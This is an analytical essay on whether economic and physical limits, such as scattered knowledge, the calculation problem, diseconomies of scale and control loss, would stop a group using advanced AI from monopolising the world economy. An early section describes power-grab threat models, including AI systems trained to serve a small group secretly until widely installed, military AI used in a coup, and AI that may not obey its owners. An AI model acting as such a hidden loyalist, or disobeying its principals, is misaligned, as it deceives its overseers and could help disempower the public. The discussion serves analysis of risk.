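# Physical limits on economic monopoly and the concentration of power

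## The claim and the worry it answers

A monopoly is a market with one seller, or with one so large that the others barely constrain its price. Many firms have monopolised a single good or region, but no firm, family or government has monopolised most of the world's goods at once. Economists and historians give several reasons. Knowledge of what people want and what workshops can make is scattered among millions of people. Large organisations spend much of their effort on internal coordination. Goods cost money to move, factories take years to build, and a distant province is hard to hold against the people who live there. These obstacles are physical limits in a loose sense, because they arise from the time, material and effort that control takes, and they would remain even without competition laws.

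Advanced AI has reopened the question of how strong these limits are. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. A group with such systems might plan, manage and eventually build and fight without the many people whose cooperation it now needs. Sceptics doubt that this would give the group control of the world. *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), from the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, calls it unrealistic to assume that superior calculating power would bring unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. This objection was made about an AGI acting for itself, but it applies equally to people who own one.

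### The worry

*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, defines its subject as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. 80,000 Hours ranks this among the world's most pressing problems but says it is very unsure of the problem's scope. It describes three routes to this outcome, which could combine.

One route to concentrated power is a power grab, in which people use AI to seize an existing institution. They might control the military's AI systems and stage a coup, or train AI systems that secretly serve them and wait until a government has installed those systems everywhere. A second route is economic. A government that draws its revenue from a few AI companies instead of from working citizens loses a selfish reason to look after those citizens, and a company or country could outgrow the rest of the world combined.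 The third route is interference with what people know, through secrecy, biased AI advisers, mass persuasion, or change too fast for outsiders to follow.

None of these routes leads directly to the end state. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so even seizing the most powerful government would fall far short of it. It thinks interference with knowledge probably would not be enough by itself. Its main concern is that the routes reinforce each other, with wealth buying political influence, political control bringing more wealth, and a confused public resisting neither.

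Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, ask instead whether AI lets a small group severely disempower a majority of people, and whether the resulting order has become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This test is easier to meet because the group need not make *all* the important decisions, but harder because dominance that rivals could undo after ten years would not count. A physical limit that only delays a small group therefore does little to prevent permanent control unless other people use the delay.

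Physical limits constrain the economic route most directly. They also constrain power grabs that need soldiers, weapons and territory, but they hardly affect interference with knowledge, because sending a persuasive message anywhere costs almost nothing. Somewhat surprisingly, they play little part in the case against the worry as 80,000 Hours presents it. Its list of reasons why power might stay distributed includes a low ceiling on what AI can do, weak feedback from using AI to improve AI, a strong response from regulators and voters, and distrust of AI systems that may not obey their owners. It doesn't mention freight, factories or the cost of running an enormous organisation.

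### The claim as an argument

In its strongest form the sceptics' claim runs as follows.

1. To control many markets, a group needs information about them, an organisation to act on that information, transport, physical assets such as mines and factories, and enough force (its own or a friendly state's) to keep what it has.
2. Past some size, each of these costs more for every further market than it did for the last.
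3. The gain from a further market does not rise to match.
4. Rivals who stay small escape the extra costs, and can undersell the group or break away from it.
5. So a small group cannot reach control over most markets or, if it does by some accident, cannot keep it.

The argument fails without its premises about gains and rivals, which people often leave out in conversation. A firm can bear rising costs as long as its gains rise too, and a large, wasteful firm can survive for a long time if it has no rival to undersell it.

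The argument is strong largely because it lists so many needs. If control requires all five, the scarcest one limits how much a group can control, and a group with perfect information but no ships cannot gain control. AI that made planning effortless would then change fairly little. But a group can often do without something on the list or get it from others. It can hire carriers, leave knowledge of each trade to its managers, and rely on the courts and police of the state where it is based.

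The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone. Rising costs imply that a ceiling exists but do not determine its height. A ceiling at 40% of world output would satisfy every premise and would not be reassuring, so the argument needs evidence about the size of these effects as well as their direction.

### Two brakes on growth by size

In his essay *Balance of Power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, asks why the largest actor has not already taken over everything. If an actor with twice its rival's resources can make somewhat more than twice the progress, the ratio of their resources grows every year, and the larger actor eventually holds nearly everything.

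As a hypothetical example, suppose the larger actor grows at 6% a year and the smaller at 5%. A two-to-one ratio between them would take about 73 years to become four to one, and in that time wars, bad heirs and new inventions could upset the order many times. If both growth rates were ten times higher, at 60% and 50%, the same widening would take less than eleven years.

Buterin names two forces that have kept this process from running to completion. Diseconomies of scale are costs that grow faster than the organisation, such as those caused by quarrels between departments, late or garbled messages, and operating far from home. Technological diffusion is the spread of a technology to people who did not invent it. This happens when employees take their skills to new jobs, poorer countries learn from trading with richer ones, engineers take apart a competitor's product, or spies steal the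 plans.

Buterin thinks both brakes have weakened. Automation lets a few people do work that once took a large staff, which removes many of the quarrels and garbled messages. Diffusion has weakened because a company can now sell the use of a product while keeping control of it. A century ago, someone who bought a machine could open it, but someone who now rents access to software on a distant server, or buys a device that the maker has locked, can use the technology without being able to study or alter it. In his view, ideas may spread faster than ever, but control over the products does not spread with them. Technical progress is also faster, so a given advantage takes less time to grow into a large one, as in the example above.

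Diseconomies of scale slow the leader, while diffusion helps its competitors catch up. If AI abolished the diseconomies but every new technique still reached competitors within months, several very large organisations would grow side by side. If diffusion stopped but large organisations remained as clumsy as ever, the leader would keep its secrets but have trouble making full use of them. Growth by size runs unchecked only if both brakes fail. The sceptics' argument also depends on both, because its premise of rising costs describes diseconomies of scale, and small rivals can undersell a giant only if their technology is about as good.

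### Four kinds of control

"Control of the world's markets" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement comes from people using it in different senses.

Directing all production means deciding what every workplace makes, with what materials and for whom. A central planner attempts this, and the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind can gather the knowledge it requires.

Owning most productive assets is much easier than running them. An owner collects the income and can dismiss the managers, but doesn't need to know how any of the plants work. Prices and competition between the managers can work as they did before, so one family could own most of the world's shares even if Hayek was entirely right about central planning.

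A bottleneck is an input or route that many producers need and few can supply. Whoever controls it has power over those producers without owning or directing them. The Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil before the current war in the Middle East closed it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that the closure would have taken 0.9 percentage points off world growth in 2026 if nobody had adjusted, as Global Times reported in *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). But producers rerouted oil and pumped more elsewhere, and buyers ran down stocks. These measures, along with a world economy that uses less oil per unit of output than it once did, reduced the net loss to about 0.3 points. Petya Koeva Brooks of the IMF said that the effect of the measures was fading as the war dragged on, according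 to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

Coercion is rule by force or the threat of it. A ruler can tax a steel mill, confiscate it or shut it down without knowing how to make steel. He needs soldiers or machines that obey him, and victims who cannot escape.

A limit on one of these kinds of control need not limit the others. Freight costs protect a local cement maker from distant competitors but not from a local army. Long construction times slow a group trying to own most of the world's factories, but they strengthen a group that already holds a bottleneck, because its customers must wait years for an alternative. Proving that nobody could *run* the world economy would therefore not prove that nobody could own it, squeeze it or rule it.

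In practice, a group can also use one of the four kinds of control to gain another. Profits from a bottleneck can buy assets, and force can seize them. The rich can lose this way too, because ownership consists of claims that courts and police enforce, and a government can quickly wipe out a fortune by no longer enforcing them. Anyone who relies on a limit to one kind of control therefore has to ask whether a group could gain another kind and convert it to get the same result.

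### Impossible, too costly, or slow

Limits also differ in strength, and some cannot be overcome with any amount of money or technology. No signal travels faster than light, so a controller on one side of the planet always learns of events on the other side after a short delay.

Far more often, something is possible but too expensive. A merchant could ship gravel across an ocean but would go bankrupt doing it. Such limits depend on prices and motives, so they weaken when costs fall and do not bind an actor willing to lose money for power. 80,000 Hours notes that an actor trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to accept such a loss by giving up some of the gains from trade.

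Other limits only cause delay. A power station takes years to build, but it can still be built. The delay is useful because it gives competitors time to catch up and legislatures time to act. It is less useful if the people who might object cannot see what is happening, or if the delay becomes shorter.

The sceptics are justified in saying "cannot" only if economic control is impossible or so expensive that nobody would ever choose to pay for it. Most of the familiar obstacles only make control expensive or slow, and the builders of advanced AI promise to reduce both costs and delays. The sceptics may still be right, since a cost can fall by half and remain prohibitive. But the absence of a world monopoly over past centuries is evidence about past costs and doesn't settle what future costs will be.

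### How large the largest are now

80,000 Hours put the revenue of Walmart, then the largest company by revenue, at $680 billion, or about 0.6% of a world gross domestic product (GDP) of $110 trillion. Amazon has since overtaken Walmart, with sales of $717 billion in 2025 (Meyersohn, CNN, *Amazon overtakes Walmart to lead the world in sales*). Walmart's sales were $713.2 billion for the twelve months to the end of January 2026 (Transport Topics, *Amazon Dethrones Walmart as World's Biggest Company by Sales*). The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) put world output at $118.2 trillion in 2025, so the largest company's revenue is still about 0.6% of world output.

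| 2025 | Amount | Relative to world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, revenue | $717 billion | 0.6% |
| Walmart, revenue | $713 billion | 0.6% |
| 500 largest companies, revenue | $43.1 trillion | 36% |
| 500 largest companies, profit | $3.39 trillion | 2.9% |
| China, GDP | $19.6 trillion | 17% |
| United States, GDP | $30.8 trillion | 26% |

The figures for the 500 largest companies come from the Global 500, an annual list by Fortune (2026). Fortune describes the companies' revenue of $43.1 trillion as more than one-third of world GDP. In a newsletter on the day of the list's release, it gave the share as two-thirds, which is an arithmetic error. Even the correct fraction is misleading, because revenue and GDP measure different things.

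GDP includes only the value each firm adds, which is its sales minus what it bought from other firms to make its product. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2 and the baker sells the bread for $4, the three have total revenues of $7 but add only $4 to GDP. For the same reason, the revenues of all the world's firms add up to well over 100% of world GDP.

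American companies do not normally report value added, but it can be roughly estimated. If Walmart pays suppliers three-quarters of its $713 billion revenue, a plausible proportion for such a business, its value added is at most $178 billion. That is 0.15% of world GDP, a quarter of the usual figure. For the whole Global 500, value added is approximately wages plus profits, with something on top for depreciation, interest and taxes. The companies employ 70.2 million people. If each costs $60,000 a year (an assumption that affects the result), wages and profits together make $7.6 trillion, or about 6% of world GDP. The remaining items might bring that to a tenth, which is still far below a third.

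Countries are about ten times larger. 80,000 Hours wrote that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, but the United States now earns slightly more than that at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries, the American share is about 15%. This output belongs to many millions of households and firms rather than to one actor, and the US government decides how to use only part of it.

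By these measures the world is nowhere near having a single owner or planner, but they are poor measures of a bottleneck. Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Each of these companies has revenue of less than 1% of world GDP.

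## Scattered knowledge and central direction

Information is the first thing sceptics say a group would need. To direct the world's production, the group would have to know what people want, what each workplace can make, and what every material would be worth in some other use. Economists have disagreed for a century about whether any central office could know these things. Their argument was about socialist governments, but much of it also applies to a private company.

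### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, that a state which owned all the means of production could not use them rationally. His argument concerns capital goods, the machines, steel and half-finished parts used to make other things. A socialist state can let shoppers buy bread and coats, so those goods can have prices. But if the state owns every blast furnace, nobody trades blast furnaces, so they have no market price. Engineers can tell a planner that a steel bridge and a concrete bridge would both stand, but without market prices for capital goods he cannot work out which bridge would use up materials that were more valuable elsewhere.

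The problem of central direction would remain even if no one were lazy. In *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization*, the economist Peter Klein (1996) supposes that everyone works as hard for the planner as for a private employer, and points out that the planner still has to decide what to tell them to do.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. The board would start with arbitrary prices and order the managers of state firms to pick the cheapest mix of inputs at those prices, and to expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price of steel if steel ran short and lower the price if steel piled up. According to Klein, nearly all economists accepted this as a reply to Mises, but Mises himself did not. He granted that an official might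 imitate the manager of an existing plant, but the harder decisions are whether the plant should exist at all, and what to build in its place. In a market, investors make those decisions by risking their own capital on guesses about the future, and Mises thought that nobody could be asked to "play speculation and investment" with capital that belongs to the state.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from prices to knowledge. Much of what matters in an economy is knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, which changes by the hour, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty or which warehouse has spare stock to cover an interruption in supplies. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot easily write it down or pass it on. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the people who have the knowledge,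 and that prices let them take account of everyone else's circumstances. When the price of tin rises, a manufacturer uses less of it without needing to find out whether a mine has flooded or somebody has invented a new use for the metal.

Sensors and software can reduce Hayek's problem by carrying more local knowledge to the centre, but they don't reduce Mises's problem if he was right that the prices arise only when separate owners trade.

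### One owner and no outside prices

The American economist Murray Rothbard noticed that Mises's argument doesn't depend on the owner being a state. In *Man, Economy, and State* (1962), he argued that a private firm that bought up the whole economy would be just as unable to calculate.

Rothbard's example is a company that owns two plants, one supplying the other. The upstream plant spends 100 ounces of gold on inputs and makes a part. The downstream plant spends 15 ounces on labour and land to finish the part, then sells the product for 140. The company is profitable overall, but it needs to know how much each plant earns. If other firms trade the same part at 103 ounces, the company can book an imaginary sale to itself at that price. The upstream plant then earns 3%, and the downstream plant, with costs of 118, earns about 19% (Rothbard mistakenly printed 29%). With interest at 5%, the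 company should shrink the upstream plant, or close it and buy the part from another firm.

Now suppose no other firm makes the part. If the company's accountants value it at 115 ounces, the upstream plant earns 15% and the downstream plant less than 8%, which reverses the advice. Rothbard held that any such figure would be arbitrary. He inferred that no firm in a free market can take over all trade in any capital good, and that losses would mount as a growing firm took over one market after another.

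Klein restates this as an upper limit on the size of a firm. A company can grow without meeting the calculation problem as long as outside markets remain for everything its divisions sell to each other. The problem begins when it becomes the only maker and the only user of some part. Klein compares this to the situation of the Soviet Union. That country lasted about seventy years, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Mises's "impossible", such as Salerno's in *Why a Socialist Economy is “Impossible”*. Mises explained its survival by saying that Soviet planners borrowed foreign prices. If he was right, a planner who ruled the whole world would do worse than one who ruled half of it, because there would be no foreign prices left to copy.

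Rothbard's limit works through losses, however. He thought a state could exceed it, because officials who can tax need not fear a loss. The same exemption would cover a group willing to lose money for power, or a company that a state keeps in business. A commentary published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) applies the calculation argument to the internal planning of large corporations that depend on state privileges.

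### How tight the limit is

Companies use internal prices for parts that have no market. Klein reports that they usually add a margin to the cost of making the part, or let the two divisions bargain. He claims only that these prices contain less information than market prices, which is a milder claim than Rothbard's. He expected firms that use market-based internal prices to outperform the others in the long run, but admitted that there was little empirical work on the question. He also noticed that innovating firms are especially likely to use parts that nobody else makes. Some of these firms succeed, so firms must often be able to manage without an outside price.

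A company can also compute internal prices for its parts without an outside market, if it knows every production method open to it and the value of every final product. It calculates how much one more unit of each part would add to the total value of its output, an amount economists call the part's shadow price. Even a firm that owned everything could observe what shoppers pay, since Rothbard accepted that consumer goods would always have a market. He still rejected the method, because its equations describe an economy in which all future data are known, and nobody in such an economy needs to calculate profit and loss. Much of the later dispute about computers is over whether a sufficiently well-informed planner could collect the facts that determine the values of capital goods, or whether those values depend on rival guesses about the future that people make only when their own money is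 at risk.

A monopolist that leaves other markets alone avoids this difficulty. A company that controlled all the world's lithium could still buy its trucks, electricity and labour at market prices and calculate its profit. Klein notes that, for Rothbard, even one other producer of a part is enough to provide an external price. Rothbard's limit would therefore not stop a group that owned 90% of the capacity for every capital good and left the rest to independent firms, although prices in such thin markets would depend heavily on what the group itself chose to buy.

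The same goes for shares. A family that owned 90% of every company would still see share prices from trading in the other 10%. If it bought that too, it could order its companies to bid against each other for parts. This would be close to Lange's scheme, and Mises's objection about investment would apply. So this argument rules out an owner of everything far more convincingly than an owner of nearly everything, even though the difference matters little to people who own nothing.

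Rothbard also makes an argument that would hold even if calculation were easy. In a later chapter of *Man, Economy, and State*, he imagines a cartel of all owners of land and capital that agrees to underpay workers. Any member could leave, offer a higher wage and take the best workers, so the cartel would break up. This assumes that members are free to leave and that the cartel needs workers. A group that ruled by force could punish anyone who left, and if machines did most of the work, a rival would find few underpaid workers to hire away.

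### The size of the calculation

Lange came to believe that computers had ended the debate. In a 1965 essay that Klein quotes, he proposed to feed the equations to a computer and get the solution in less than a second. "So what's the trouble?" he asked his critics. His proposal treats planning as arithmetic on data that somebody has already collected, and even that arithmetic is very hard.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would take. He assumed that planners know all their resources and production methods, and have given every product a weight that says how much they value it. Choosing the outputs with the greatest total value is then a problem in linear programming, a technique that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for industrial planning. The best general methods need a number of steps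 proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to decide, m is the number of constraints (so much steel, so many hours of machine time) and ε is the error that the planners will tolerate. If constraints multiply along with products, the work grows roughly as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher answer saves very little, because the error enters only through its logarithm.

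Shalizi used the economist Alec Nove's count of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983. A desktop computer of 2012 could solve a planning problem of that size in minutes, and he generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities and the computation takes about a thousand years. With a million locations, it takes 10^21 times as much work as the original problem.

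These figures are for one desktop machine, and a large organisation would use more than one. If a hundred thousand machines, each a hundred times as fast, divided the work perfectly, they would solve the thousand-year problem in about 53 minutes, but the version with a million locations would still take them about three million years. More computing power therefore makes much larger problems solvable, but does not remove the limit. The assumption of perfect division also strongly favours the planners, and Shalizi doubts that economic problems split up so neatly, since nearly every product competes with the others for labour, power and transport.

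Shalizi lists other problems that faster computers would not solve. Many activities have fixed costs, as when an airline must pay for a whole flight however few people board it. These costs violate the mathematical conditions that the efficient methods require, and no general method handles such problems well. People also lie to planners about what their factories can do. Somebody must also decide how much weight to give each good. An ordinary firm can use money profit, but profit is a claim on goods that others produce, so it means nothing to someone who owns the entire economy. That owner would have to say how many towels he would give up for one more nappy, and so on through millions of goods. Shalizi thinks that a dictator could not do this and would have to leave most of the weights to subordinates. A ruler who cared about only a few things, such as weapons, would presumably mind less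 if the other weights were chosen carelessly.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott, who wrote *Towards a New Socialism* with the economist Allin Cottrell, replied to such pessimism that real economies are much simpler than the general case. A table of which goods go into which others is almost entirely zeros. Bread, for example, requires no ball bearings. If a plan has n quantities, each needing only k inputs on average, a computer can find the total requirements to within an error of ε in time proportional to k × n × log(1/ε). For 12 billion quantities, a hundred inputs each and an error of one in a million, that is about 17 trillion steps. A desktop doing a hundred billion steps a second would need about three minutes, ignoring memory and constant factors.

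Shalizi replies in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, that this solves an easier problem. Cockshott's method takes a finished list of outputs and a single fixed recipe for each product, then adds up the inputs. The planners must already have decided what to make and how to make it. A factory that could use either more steel or more labour must know which is scarcer before it can choose, and Mises was asking about that choice. Shalizi seems to me right on this narrow point, because adding up requirements is only one step in choosing a plan. Neither he nor Cockshott claims that planning is impossible in principle. Shalizi accepts that it works within limited domains, given good data and a clear goal, and that these domains will grow with computing power.

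He also considers dividing the problem into pieces and having each computer solve one without accounting for most of its effects on the rest. Each computer then resembles a firm, and the mismatches between their solutions resemble the disorder of a market. Central owners could still collect the profits, but they would no longer direct production.

### AI that carries knowledge to the centre

Computing power helps only with knowledge that has reached the computer. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model what happens when AI can collect knowledge that Hayek thought would stay local. They use the model to work out who should own a business's assets to maximize total surplus.

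One of the model's examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each café has a tangible asset, the shop and its ovens, and an information asset, the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. The tangible asset is useless without that knowledge. Managers can put effort into learning local tastes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance, so they make it only if they expect to share in the gain. The model divides the gain by the Shapley value, a rule that gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties might join. A manager who could earn more on her own therefore gets a larger share and tries harder.

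Suppose first that the knowledge is inalienable, meaning that a manager cannot hand it over. If headquarters owns both shops but works with only one manager, the other shop sits idle without its manager's knowledge, so owning it adds nothing and gives headquarters no more reason to invest. Each manager, however, can no longer leave and run her own café, so she has less reason to learn. Total surplus is therefore higher when the managers own the shops, which is Hayek's conclusion stated in terms of ownership.

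Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI could make scattered knowledge transferable. Software digitises old records, while AI systems learn tacit skills from recordings of people at work and find patterns that no person could have listed. Headquarters can then own both the shop and the knowledge, and the outcome depends on two quantities.

- λ, the coordination multiplier, is the factor by which joint direction of the assets raises the return on a further bit of investment. It is at least 1.
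- α, local autonomy, is the share of that return which a manager could get alone with her own café, compared with working alongside headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

The Shapley value puts a weight of one-sixth on what a manager and headquarters produce as a pair, and one-half on what the manager can produce alone. Central ownership multiplies the pair's part by λ but takes away the part she could produce alone. Her incentive is stronger under central ownership if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives Proposition 1, that central ownership yields the higher surplus if

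λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get a fifth of the return alone, α is 0.2 and joint direction must raise returns by more than 60%. If she could get nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

The last step adds a limit on attention. There are now N managers, each with one asset, and headquarters can process only K of the N assets in each round of decisions. It gets the benefit of coordination only on those K. For managers who are all alike, Proposition 3 states that central ownership yields the higher surplus if

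λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 managers and α still at 0.2, if headquarters can process 20 of the assets, λ must exceed about 6.0, which few businesses could achieve. The threshold falls to about 2.4 at 50 assets and about 1.2 at 100. By this reckoning, central control could be wasteful for decades and then become efficient within a few years as headquarters' capacity grows, even if the company's products and customers stay the same.

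Both propositions give sufficient conditions, so a λ below the threshold does not prove that local ownership is better. Central ownership might still be better if, for example, headquarters' own investments matter a lot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no measured values for λ or α, so the model gives a direction and a mechanism but cannot predict how large firms will become.

The threshold depends on K relative to N, and growth raises N. A headquarters that can process 100 assets can easily manage 100 cafés. If it bought 10,000, its threshold would be about 120, and it would need a hundred times the capacity to restore the original ratio. If it wanted the best plan for assets that all affect each other, Shalizi's n^3.5 scaling implies it would need about ten million times the computation. AI would have to improve very fast for a company's capacity to keep up as it expanded across the whole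 economy.

The model also leaves out the problem that worried Rothbard, because it assumes that the parties know what their output is worth, whoever owns the assets. Its case for local ownership is that ownership gives human managers a reason to make an effort. An AI system might study local tastes simply because its owner told it to, which would make central ownership more attractive than the formulas imply.

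### Shops and statistics

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mainly from retailing, where headquarters began taking decisions away from shops long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to promote, and when to call in more staff or give away samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. Walmart started linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 had a system that generated restocking orders for each store. Central managers chose what every store would sell and in what quantities.

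Over the same decades, American retailing became more concentrated. Single-store firms' share of retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. The four largest firms' share of the sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown, more in sales than in staff.

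This fits the model, but over the same period roads improved, imports became cheaper, and private equity funds bought up small chains. The evidence also concerns only one kind of centralisation. Walmart centrally makes the stocking decisions that Hayek's shopkeeper would have made, but it still buys most of its goods from independent suppliers at negotiated prices, so it keeps the markets that Rothbard thought a firm must have.

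National figures can also mislead about competition. *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021), by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter, found that concentration in the United States had risen nationally since 1990 while falling in local markets. Both can happen when a large chain enters new towns. If a hundred towns of equal size each have two grocers who split the trade equally, each grocer has half the local market and 0.5% of the national one. If a chain then opens in every town and takes a third of the trade, leaving a third to each of the old grocers, the largest local share falls from a half to a third and the largest national share rises from 0.5% to 33%.

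The local figure matters more to shoppers, because they buy groceries near home and a third shop gives them another choice. But a report on who controls an economy should give more weight to the national figure, because one head office now decides what a third of the country can find on the shelves. The local decline is also disputed. Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo used census data on the products each store sells and found that local retail concentration had risen too, though they agree that chains spreading into new places account for most of the national increase.

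### Knowledge that may stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer several reasons why the centre might not take over everything. AI systems learn best from common cases, but many fields have many rare ones with little or no data. An experienced radiologist, for example, may recognise a disease that hardly appears in the training data. People's tastes can also be too idiosyncratic to predict well from past purchases. During upheavals, local people may react sooner than a head office that is still relying on last month's data (signals also take time to travel, though the delay is tiny over most distances on Earth). Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the local advantage in rare cases and idiosyncratic tastes to shrink as AI systems collect more data and learn to generalise from fewer examples. That seems likely, although new products and tastes will keep producing cases that nobody has recorded.

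Knowledge can also flow outwards. If a small café can rent software that holds what a large chain has learned, it gets some of the advantages of size without selling itself to the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could make local ownership workable where it wasn't before, but they think central ownership would still win where assets depend heavily on each other.

Laws can also prevent central control, even where it would be cheaper. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop companies from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot. These laws depend on a government that is willing and able to enforce them against the company concerned.

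People may also stop supplying the knowledge. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) note in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that information costs almost nothing to copy, so its producers struggle to charge for it. AI makes it easier to extract value from whatever is public, and most of that value goes to those with the capital to exploit it. They see no natural limit to the concentration that could follow, but they expect people who get nothing in return to share less, keep important information secret and resist surveillance. A café manager, for example, has a reason to write less in her notes if she knows they will be used to train her replacement. They want journalists, researchers and others to bargain as groups over the use of their information.

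Economists of the Austrian school reject the idea that AI could collect the information a planner needs. Rothbard had already written that rational calculation has nothing to do with solving equations, and he blamed Hayek for making it sound as though a faster computer would help. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela updated this reply in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023). They argue that owners discover what resources are worth by bidding for them and making profits or losses, so prices do not summarise facts that already existed, and without owners AI would have nothing to collect.

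The objection is strong for investment in things that don't yet exist. No record shows what people would have paid for a product that nobody has made, so an AI planner would have to guess, as investors do. The objection is weaker for restocking a supermarket, where Walmart's computers had displaced local judgement by the 1990s. It also doesn't show that guesses must come from separate owners. A single company could run many AI systems with different forecasts, give each a budget and increase the budgets of those that guessed well. Mises would have called this playing at investment, since the systems risk nothing of their own. But fund managers at large banks also invest other people's money, and the banks still learn something about each manager's judgement from the losses.

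## Running a very large organisation with few people

Even if a head office knew exactly what every workplace should do, it would still have to get the work done. Until now that has meant hiring people, passing orders down through managers and checking the results. Economists have long suspected that very large firms break down at this stage. If they are right, better information alone will not produce a firm that runs the world. AI might make the task easier by passing orders down more accurately and by making most of the employees unnecessary.

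### Why one firm does not make everything

The economist Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the hope of monopoly profit gives a firm a reason to expand without limit. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) recounts that Austin Robinson in 1934 and Ronald Coase in 1937 both thought the difficulty of coordination stops this expansion. In Coase's account, a firm can make a part or buy it, and it grows as long as organising one more transaction internally costs less than using the market. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, traces a branch of economics to this rule, which he calls a tautology. The rule identifies the point where growth stops but doesn't explain why internal costs should rise.

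Later economists offered reasons why large firms are hard to run. Employees have their own aims, and an owner cannot watch every employee. Economists call this the agency problem. Large firms also find it hard to reward good work and tend to pay for rank and length of service instead, partly because a big bonus for a junior employee can threaten his seniors. Senior managers who answer to nobody in particular may start running the firm for their own benefit. *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?* (Canbäck, Samouel and Price, 2006) groups such problems together as bureaucratic failure.

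They also describe how a firm's cost per unit usually changes as output grows. It falls at first, stays roughly flat over a wide range, and rises only when the firm is very large, if at all. The flat range explains why very large firms and small ones survive in the same trade. It also means that costs may start to rise too late to prevent a monopoly.

### Williamson's model of control loss

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) is the best-known attempt to derive a maximum size for a firm. It rests on control loss, the share of an instruction's intent that is lost at each level of an organisation. A director who can supervise only ten people must put managers between herself and everyone else, and each manager may misunderstand her, even if all of them are honest and hard-working. Her attention is also limited, so to learn about a new division she has to give up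 some detail about the old ones, and her orders to all of them become vaguer.

Suppose that each manager has s subordinates, the firm has n levels, and each subordinate carries out a fraction α of what their superior intended. The bottom level then has s^(n−1) workers. An order takes n − 1 steps to reach them, so they carry out a fraction α^(n−1) of what the director intended. With ten subordinates per manager and six levels, there are 100,000 workers at the bottom. They carry out 59% of what the director intended if α is 0.9, and 95% if α is 0.99.

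Williamson takes useful output to be proportional to both the number of workers and the intent that reaches them, which makes it (αs)^(n−1). A worker at the bottom earns a wage w, and each level above earns β times as much as the one below. Adding up the levels gives a wage bill very close to w × s^n/(s − β). If the product sells for P and needs other inputs costing r per unit, profit is

(P − r) × (αs)^(n−1) − w × s^n/(s − β)

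An extra level multiplies the wage bill by s but multiplies output by only αs. As long as α is below 1, wages must eventually overtake revenue, however profitable the firm was when it was small. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the most profitable number of levels:

α^(n−1) = w/(P − r) × s/(s − β) × ln s/ln(αs)

The right-hand side hardly changes with α, but the left-hand side is extremely sensitive to it and so determines the size of the firm. The table below assumes ten subordinates per manager, pay that rises by half at each level, and workers who would earn the firm twice their wage if they carried out its intentions perfectly. These values are illustrative and are not Williamson's.

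| Intent surviving each step (α) | Share reaching workers in a six-level firm | Most profitable number of levels | Workers at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 44% | 4 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 59% | 5 | 10,000 |
| 92% | 66% | 7 | 1 million |
| 95% | 77% | 11 | 10 billion |

Going from 90% to 95% raises the ceiling a millionfold, to more workers than there are people alive. The firm would then run out of staff and customers before control loss limited its size (the model assumes the firm can sell any quantity at the same price). So control loss could be a tight limit or no limit at all, depending on a few percentage points in a number that is very hard to measure.

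The number of subordinates per manager also matters. If a manager could handle a hundred people instead of ten, orders would reach a million workers in three steps instead of six, and at 90% per step the surviving share would be 73% instead of 53%. A human firm would gain less than this, because a manager with a hundred subordinates has little time for each, so α falls.

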